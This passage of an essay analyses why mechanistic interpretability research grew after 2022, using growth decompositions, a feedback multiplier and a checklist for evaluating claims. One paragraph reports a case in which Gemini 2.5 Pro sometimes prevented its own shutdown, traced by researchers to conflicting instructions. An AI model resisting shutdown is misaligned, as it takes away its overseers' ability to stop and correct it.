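DeepMind's March 2025 announcement came early enough that it could have had some effect on that year's interpretability preprints, but they still grew 2.6-fold. This fits self-sustaining growth, though many of those projects must have begun before March. The preprint search also covers both sparse autoencoders and probing, so researchers who switched to probes because of the team's results would still be counted. Splitting the count by method would show whether researchers had switched.

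Work on sparse autoencoders continued. The ICML paper that tested them on artificial data appeared in 2026, and in June Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new kind developed by research fellows. Some researchers outside the two laboratories also kept the original ambition of understanding whole networks. Cammarata, at Goodfire, reports that with ordinary improvements to an image network's design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret.

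So the field kept going and some of its subject matter changed, which both explanations partly predict. The two laboratories also continued to employ interpretability researchers, so nobody has yet seen how the field would grow without them. DeepMind's change also involved few people. Eight signed its December post, while Wiblin estimated that the whole field had hundreds of people in 2025, so any slowdown would have to come mostly from the team's influence on others.

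That influence is hard to measure because of the reflection problem. At about the same time as DeepMind's experiment, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that sparse autoencoders had shortcomings as probes, and that simpler methods could match some of their apparent strengths. If other researchers then gave up sparse autoencoders, they might have been following DeepMind or responding to the same evidence. The two groups also overlapped, since three of that paper's five authors signed DeepMind's December post.

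Relabelling could also make the field appear to shrink. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* states that the approach it recommends is broader than mechanistic interpretability. In one of its examples, researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes prevented its own shutdown. They read the model's written reasoning, saw that conflicting instructions had confused it, and confirmed this by clarifying the instructions. The same researchers might once have looked for a circuit and published a mechanistic interpretability paper.

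Many people could be affected. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. Tracking authors rather than keywords would show whether these researchers had left interpretability or only changed what they call it.

Continued growth after both turns wouldn't establish increasing returns, because a bandwagon can also keep going after the people who started it have left. A more specific prediction of increasing returns is that researchers will become less productive when a laboratory stops contributing tools and methods that others use. Someone could compare teams that relied heavily on a discontinued tool with similar teams that didn't. A large drop in the first group's output would show that the laboratory had been making others more productive.

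### Comparing places that met the same boom

The most convincing test would compare universities that experienced the same boom but started with different numbers of interpretability researchers. ChatGPT reached every university at once. If researchers make one another more productive, newcomers should do better at universities that already had many interpretability researchers.

Individual cases show how researchers could help one another. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the J-lens, a method for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A post on the forum LessWrong described an improved version, the R-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, then combined that improvement with their own to make the J++ lens, and published the code. A larger field has more people who might make such improvements, but one example can't show how much the field's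 size matters.

A comparison between universities could look like this, with invented numbers for how many papers newcomers write in their second year:

| Newcomers' subject | University with 15 interpretability researchers in 2022 | University with one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Language model agents | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The difference of 0.3 can't all be attributed to interpretability colleagues, because the first university may attract better students. Comparing newcomers to language model agents at the two universities helps check this. If both had similar numbers of agent researchers in 2022, the difference of 0.2 in that subject reflects the universities' general strengths. That leaves about 0.1 papers a year that might come from having more interpretability colleagues.

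Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for mechanistic interpretability. It would need many universities, since they differ in more than size. *The emergence of heterogeneous scaling in research institutions* (Burghardt, He and colleagues, 2021) analysed millions of papers and found that collaboration becomes denser as institutions grow, but at different rates in different institutions. Results from only two universities might therefore not hold for others.

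The comparison would also miss help that reaches everyone equally. A student with no interpretability colleagues can still download TransformerLens and ask questions online. If most of the benefits of a larger field spread this way, newcomers at the two universities might be equally productive even though β was well above 1 for the field as a whole.

Comparing subtopics would capture some of these benefits. Researchers could compare two kinds of model that improved at similar rates, where only one already had many interpretability researchers and good shared tools. If output per person then rose faster for that kind, increasing returns would be a plausible explanation. But people may have studied that kind first because it was easier to interpret.

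Random assignment would deal with this kind of selection. A fellowship programme could take applicants who are equally happy with a large or a small research group and assign them by lottery, but finding enough people would be difficult. If the number of papers fellows write typically varies by about one either way, a study would need about 390 people in each kind of group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 papers. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of half a paper, it would need about 63 in each, which several programmes could recruit together over a few years.

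## Adding up the explanations and sizing the remainder

Nobody has run such tests yet, so the only way to estimate the feedback's effect is to measure the growth and subtract what outside causes explain. But the language model boom brought grants, open weights and jobs with it, so adding up separate estimates of their effects would count some of the growth more than once. In the conference figures for 2023 to 2025, feedback could account for anything from none of the growth to about a third. In counts that start in 2022, outside causes may explain all of it.

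### Why the order of subtraction matters

Two causes are enough to show the problem. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Situation (invented) | Papers a year |
|---|---|
| No boom, no new funding | 100 |
| New funding only | 120 |
| Boom only | 200 |
| Both | 400 |

In this example, a grant programme achieves little in a quiet field but doubles output during a boom, perhaps because many more good people apply. Without the funding, the field would have produced 200 papers instead of 400, so the funding doubled output. Without the boom, it would have produced 120, so the boom raised output 3.3-fold. Both answers are correct, but multiplying them gives 6.7-fold growth, and the field grew only fourfold.

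Introducing the causes one at a time avoids the double counting, but each cause's share then depends on the order. If the boom comes first, it doubles the number of papers and funding doubles it again, so each gets half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If funding comes first, it accounts only for the rise from 100 to 120, which is 13 per cent of the growth on the same scale, and the boom gets the other 87 per cent.

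This happens in real studies too. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) divides the rise in electric cars' market share between 2015 and 2024 among six causes, including the greater variety of models on sale. Variety accounts for little of the rise if it is added first, to a market that otherwise still looks like 2015, but for much more if it is added last, because by then batteries are cheaper and the cars are better.

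### Averaging over every order

The usual solution is to calculate each cause's contribution in every possible order and take the average. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earn together, and Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, built a general method for dividing up economic outcomes on it. With two causes there are only two orders. In the invented example, using logarithms:

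| | Boom | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Boom introduced first | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Funding introduced first | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Share of the growth | 68% | 32% |

The averages add up to the logarithm of 4, apart from rounding, so nothing is counted twice or left out. *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of four properties, and only the Shapley method has all four. The method also treats all causes alike, gives nothing to a cause that never makes a difference, and gives consistent answers when outcomes are rescaled or combined. In one of the paper's examples, part of the result appears only when two causes are both present, and the method gives each cause half of that part.

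Taking logarithms first, as *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) does for economic growth, removes some of the difficulty. If funding raised output by a fifth with or without a boom, it would add 0.18 to the logarithm of output in either order, so there would be nothing to average. The order matters only when one cause changes the percentage effect of another. That seems likely here, since a grant for studying language models was more useful once there were good open models to study.

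The number of orders rises quickly with the number of causes. Six causes can be ordered in 720 ways, although an analyst can calculate them all from only 64 scenarios. Audoly and colleagues recommend grouping causes that move together, but the grouping can affect the answer. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), a study of the growth of services in 76 economies, adds up the separate shares of three related causes and warns that the total isn't the share they would get if merged into one.

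A bigger obstacle for interpretability is that most of the scenarios never happened. Nobody has seen the funding of 2023 to 2025 or the boom without the other. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) shows that an analyst can still calculate a range when some scenarios are missing. Suppose the figure of 120 papers in the invented example were unknown, but funding alone would plausibly have left the number of papers somewhere between unchanged and doubled. Funding's share of the growth would then be between 25 and 50 per cent. Such ranges can be too wide to be useful. In the study's analysis of a set of trade and labour reforms, the ranges for lower tariffs and lower firing costs overlapped, so it was impossible to tell which had mattered more.

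Sizing the remainder doesn't require dividing the credit between outside causes. If the boom and the funding are both outside causes, we subtract their joint effect, which is fourfold in the example. The division does matter to a funder who wants to know what grants achieve. It also matters when only one of the causes came from outside, because then only that cause's effect should be subtracted.

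### The feedback multiplier

The remainder isn't yet a measure of how strong the feedback was, because feedback needs something to amplify. Suppose an outside cause raises the number of papers by 1 per cent, and that every 1 per cent of growth brings about a further φ per cent (φ is the Greek letter phi). That further growth has the same effect in turn, so the total is

1 + φ + φ² + φ³ + … = 1 / (1 − φ)

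For an outside push of size *e*, total growth is therefore

*T* = *e* / (1 − φ)

where *T* and *e* are both logarithms of growth factors. With φ at 0.5, the field grows twice as much on the logarithmic scale as the outside causes alone would have made it grow. A push that would have doubled the field quadruples it. With φ at 0 there is no feedback.

If φ reached 1, each year's growth would produce equal growth the next year without any further push. A chain of mentors and fellows could work like that. But interpretability preprints rose only 1.2-fold in 2022 after doubling in 2021, which is hard to reconcile with a φ close to 1 unless something slowed the field that year.

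Rearranging the formula gives φ = 1 − *e*/*T*, the share of the growth, in logarithms, that the outside push doesn't account for. The multiplier therefore restates the remainder as how strong the feedback would have to be, without adding new evidence. The strength of the feedback is easier to compare with what people know about recruitment and shared tools.

### Three cases for 2023 to 2025

For labelled papers at the five conferences, *T* is 2.04 (7.7-fold growth). The boom accounts for 1.37 (3.9-fold), which leaves a remainder of 0.67. φ depends on how much of that remainder came from other outside causes.

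| Assumption | Outside push *e* | φ |
|---|---|---|
| The boom is the only outside cause | 1.37 | 0.33 |
| Other outside causes explain half the remainder | 1.71 | 0.16 |
| Other outside causes explain all of it | 2.04 | 0 |

In the first case, the boom alone would have made the field 3.9 times as large. The first round of feedback multiplies that by 1.57, the second by 1.16 and the third by 1.05, and later rounds add about 2 per cent. The effect of the feedback is noticeable but modest, as one would expect if a few good tutorials and software packages persuaded some people who were wavering.

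The second case seems the most plausible of the three, although the evidence for it is indirect. Funding, company jobs and fellowships probably had some effect on interpretability beyond what they did for language model research generally, but nobody has measured it. The base year had only 13 papers, so chance alone could put φ in the first case anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.48.

The formula also leaves out time. A newcomer who joins because of a paper may need a year to publish one, so only the first round or two of feedback may fit into a two-year period. If only one round fit, φ in the first case would have to be 0.49 rather than 0.33. But some of the papers from 2024 and 2025 were late effects of growth before 2023, and allowing for those would lower φ.

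The same arithmetic gives similar or larger values of φ for other new topics. With Khanbayov and Kurban's counts, and with the language model boom again as the only outside cause, φ is 0.25 for scaling laws, which went from 10 papers in 2023 to 63 in 2025. It is 0.40 for world models (learned simulations of an environment), which went from 4 papers to 40, and 0.55 for video generation, which went from 4 to 84. Khanbayov and Kurban picked all these topics for their fast growth, and the language model boom is probably the wrong thing to subtract for video generation. Still, 0.33 is not a sign of anything special about interpretability, because either feedback of this strength is common in new topics or the method gives values like these wherever a topic grows quickly from a small base.

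### How much of φ could be increasing returns

φ covers every kind of feedback, including a bandwagon. Two steps make up each round. First, 1 per cent more papers attracts γ (gamma) per cent more researchers. Then 1 per cent more researchers write β per cent more papers, where β is the exponent that decides whether returns are increasing. So

φ = β · γ

A φ of 0.33 could come from any of these combinations:

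| Returns | β | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Constant | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Increasing | 1.2 | 0.27 |

Even in the bottom row, most of the feedback is recruitment. If returns had been constant and the field had attracted people just as easily, φ would still have been 0.27. Increasing returns in the strict sense may therefore be much weaker than φ suggests, or absent.

Some evidence suggests that popularity matters when people choose methods. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining AI models. The most common reason for choosing a particular method was that it was easy to implement or well documented (53 per cent), while 47 per cent cited its popularity and 29 per cent cited rigorous research behind it. Choosing a method because it is popular is a bandwagon effect, while good documentation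 could contribute to increasing returns. The survey was small, though, and most respondents used attribution methods rather than mechanistic ones.

### What relabelling and the base year do to the three cases

Accounting for relabelling lowers *T* but leaves the boom unchanged, so it reduces the remainder by the same amount. If 20 of the 100 labelled papers in 2025 describe work that would have appeared anyway under another name, and all 13 papers in 2023 were new work, φ in the first case falls from 0.33 to 0.25. With 33 relabelled papers in 2025 it falls to 0.16, and with 49 it falls to zero.

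Numbers like these are possible because many more papers could have used the label than did. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model read 617 papers on explaining AI models from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024. It classed 19 per cent of them, or about 117, as mechanistic interpretability. Khanbayov and Kurban found only 40 papers with the keyword in those two years, although they searched two more conferences. The language model may have used a wider definition than the papers' authors would, and the team checked only 25 of its answers and agreed with 88 per cent of those. But if even a third of the roughly 77 extra papers had counterparts in 2025 that did use the keyword, about 26 of the 100 papers that year would be relabelled work.

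Changing the base year has a larger effect than relabelling:

| Count | *T* | φ if the boom is the only outside cause | φ if other outside causes explain half the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, 2023–2025 | 2.04 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Label, without 20 relabelled papers | 1.82 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Label, without 33 relabelled papers | 1.64 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Preprints, 2023–2025 | 1.66 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
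| Preprints, 2022–2025 | 2.09 | −0.14 or lower | No remainder |
| All interpretability, 2022–2025 | 1.48 | −0.61 or lower | No remainder |

The preprint rows use the counts in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. The last row treats 2025 as the best year for interpretability papers, though Khanbayov and Kurban don't specify which year was best.

The negative φ is more likely to come from assuming that the boom affected interpretability one for one than from growth driving people away. If 1 per cent more language model papers brought only 0.8 per cent more interpretability papers, φ estimated from the preprints would be at most 0.09 with 2022 as the base year and about 0.34 with 2023. A year's delay between the boom and the papers it prompted could explain part of the gap that remains between the two base years.

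Averaging the results for the two base years, 0.17 and −0.14, would misleadingly suggest weak feedback, when the answer depends on the starting year. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) makes the same point about a related method, which splits the difference between two groups into a part that measured characteristics explain and a part they don't. The result depends on which group serves as the reference. If one choice gives a positive figure and the other a negative one, their average looks like a small effect and hides the disagreement.

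### Why the remainder is neither a ceiling nor a floor

The remainder equals the effect of feedback only if the subtraction removed every outside cause and nothing else. It probably missed some outside causes and also removed some of the effect of feedback.

Unmeasured outside causes make the remainder too large only if they helped interpretability more than they helped language model research, because the subtraction already removes whatever helped both equally. Cheaper computing and AI coding assistants probably helped both about equally for the most part. Company hiring for interpretability teams and new safety concerns that made looking inside models more urgent are more likely to have inflated the remainder. The move from forums to conferences also inflates it. If such influences added 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, or a 1.35-fold increase, φ in the first case would be 0.18 instead of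 0.33.

The remainder can also be too small, because some of the causes subtracted may themselves be results of feedback. Early results attract funders, so an analyst who subtracts all funding as an outside cause removes growth that the field produced itself. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* suggests that money often followed the research. It lists only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, and calculates that the field published 37 times as many papers as that sum would predict at the average rate for safety topics. That figure is surely too low, because it leaves out company budgets and grants made under broader headings. But it is consistent with the fact that the largest investments in the field came after much of its growth.

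Jobs raise the same problem. The post describes a wave of small organisations founded in 2024, including the interpretability companies Goodfire, Transluce, Guide Labs, Tilde and Simplex. These companies could hardly have raised money to sell interpretability tools before anyone had developed the methods, so subtracting the people they hired would treat part of the field's own growth as an outside cause.

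The language model count includes some interpretability papers, so the field is partly being compared with itself, and the count could contain feedback. The overlap is too small to matter. Even if all 113 labelled papers from 2023 and 2025 were also language model papers, removing them would lower the growth of language model research only from 3.94-fold to 3.89-fold.

It matters more if interpretability helped attract people to language model research, or to AI safety in general. If a tenth of the growth attributed to the boom, measured in logarithms, was really feedback from interpretability, φ in the first case would rise to 0.40, though a tenth seems high. Unmeasured causes would partly cancel this error. If they were worth 0.3, φ would be 0.25 with both included.

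Finally, φ is a net figure. A larger field also has more people competing for the same fellowship places and easy problems. If this crowding reduced growth while shared tools increased it, the remainder would show only the difference. Strong increasing returns could therefore leave a small remainder if something else offset them, and a large remainder could arise without any increasing returns.

### A checklist for claims about the field

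Someone who reads that interpretability "took off because success bred success" can check the claim with five questions.

1. Which papers, people or projects does the claim count, and is the definition the same in every year? The measure of the boom needs the same scrutiny. Khanbayov and Kurban found 3,720 papers in 2025 with "language model" somewhere in their keywords, but only about 1,296 under the single label "large language models".

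2. What is the base year, and does the conclusion survive moving it by a year? Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, grew about 16-fold between 2022 and 2025 but only 2.8-fold between 2023 and 2025. A claim that holds for only one starting year is weak, particularly if the topic had fewer than about 20 papers then.

3. What is the comparison group? Growth of 7.7-fold looks extraordinary beside AI research as a whole and ordinary beside AI safety. The fairest comparison is with topics that were about as large at the start and that nobody picked because they grew.

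4. What did the analyst subtract, and how? If there were several causes, the analyst should have subtracted their joint effect or averaged over the possible orders, not added up separate estimates. It is also worth asking whether any of the "outside" causes, such as venture capital or jobs at interpretability companies, came from the field's earlier success.

5. Did anyone measure output per researcher? Without this, the evidence can show feedback but not increasing returns. The researchers must be the authors of the papers counted, and newcomers should be compared with earlier newcomers. Papers are also a doubtful measure of output. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77 per cent of the papers they studied proposed a new method, while only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and they argue that "we lack a clear empirical signal of progress". They direct this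 mainly at methods meant to help users, not at basic research on how networks work. Even so, a convincing claim about basic research would need a practical test as well as a count of papers.
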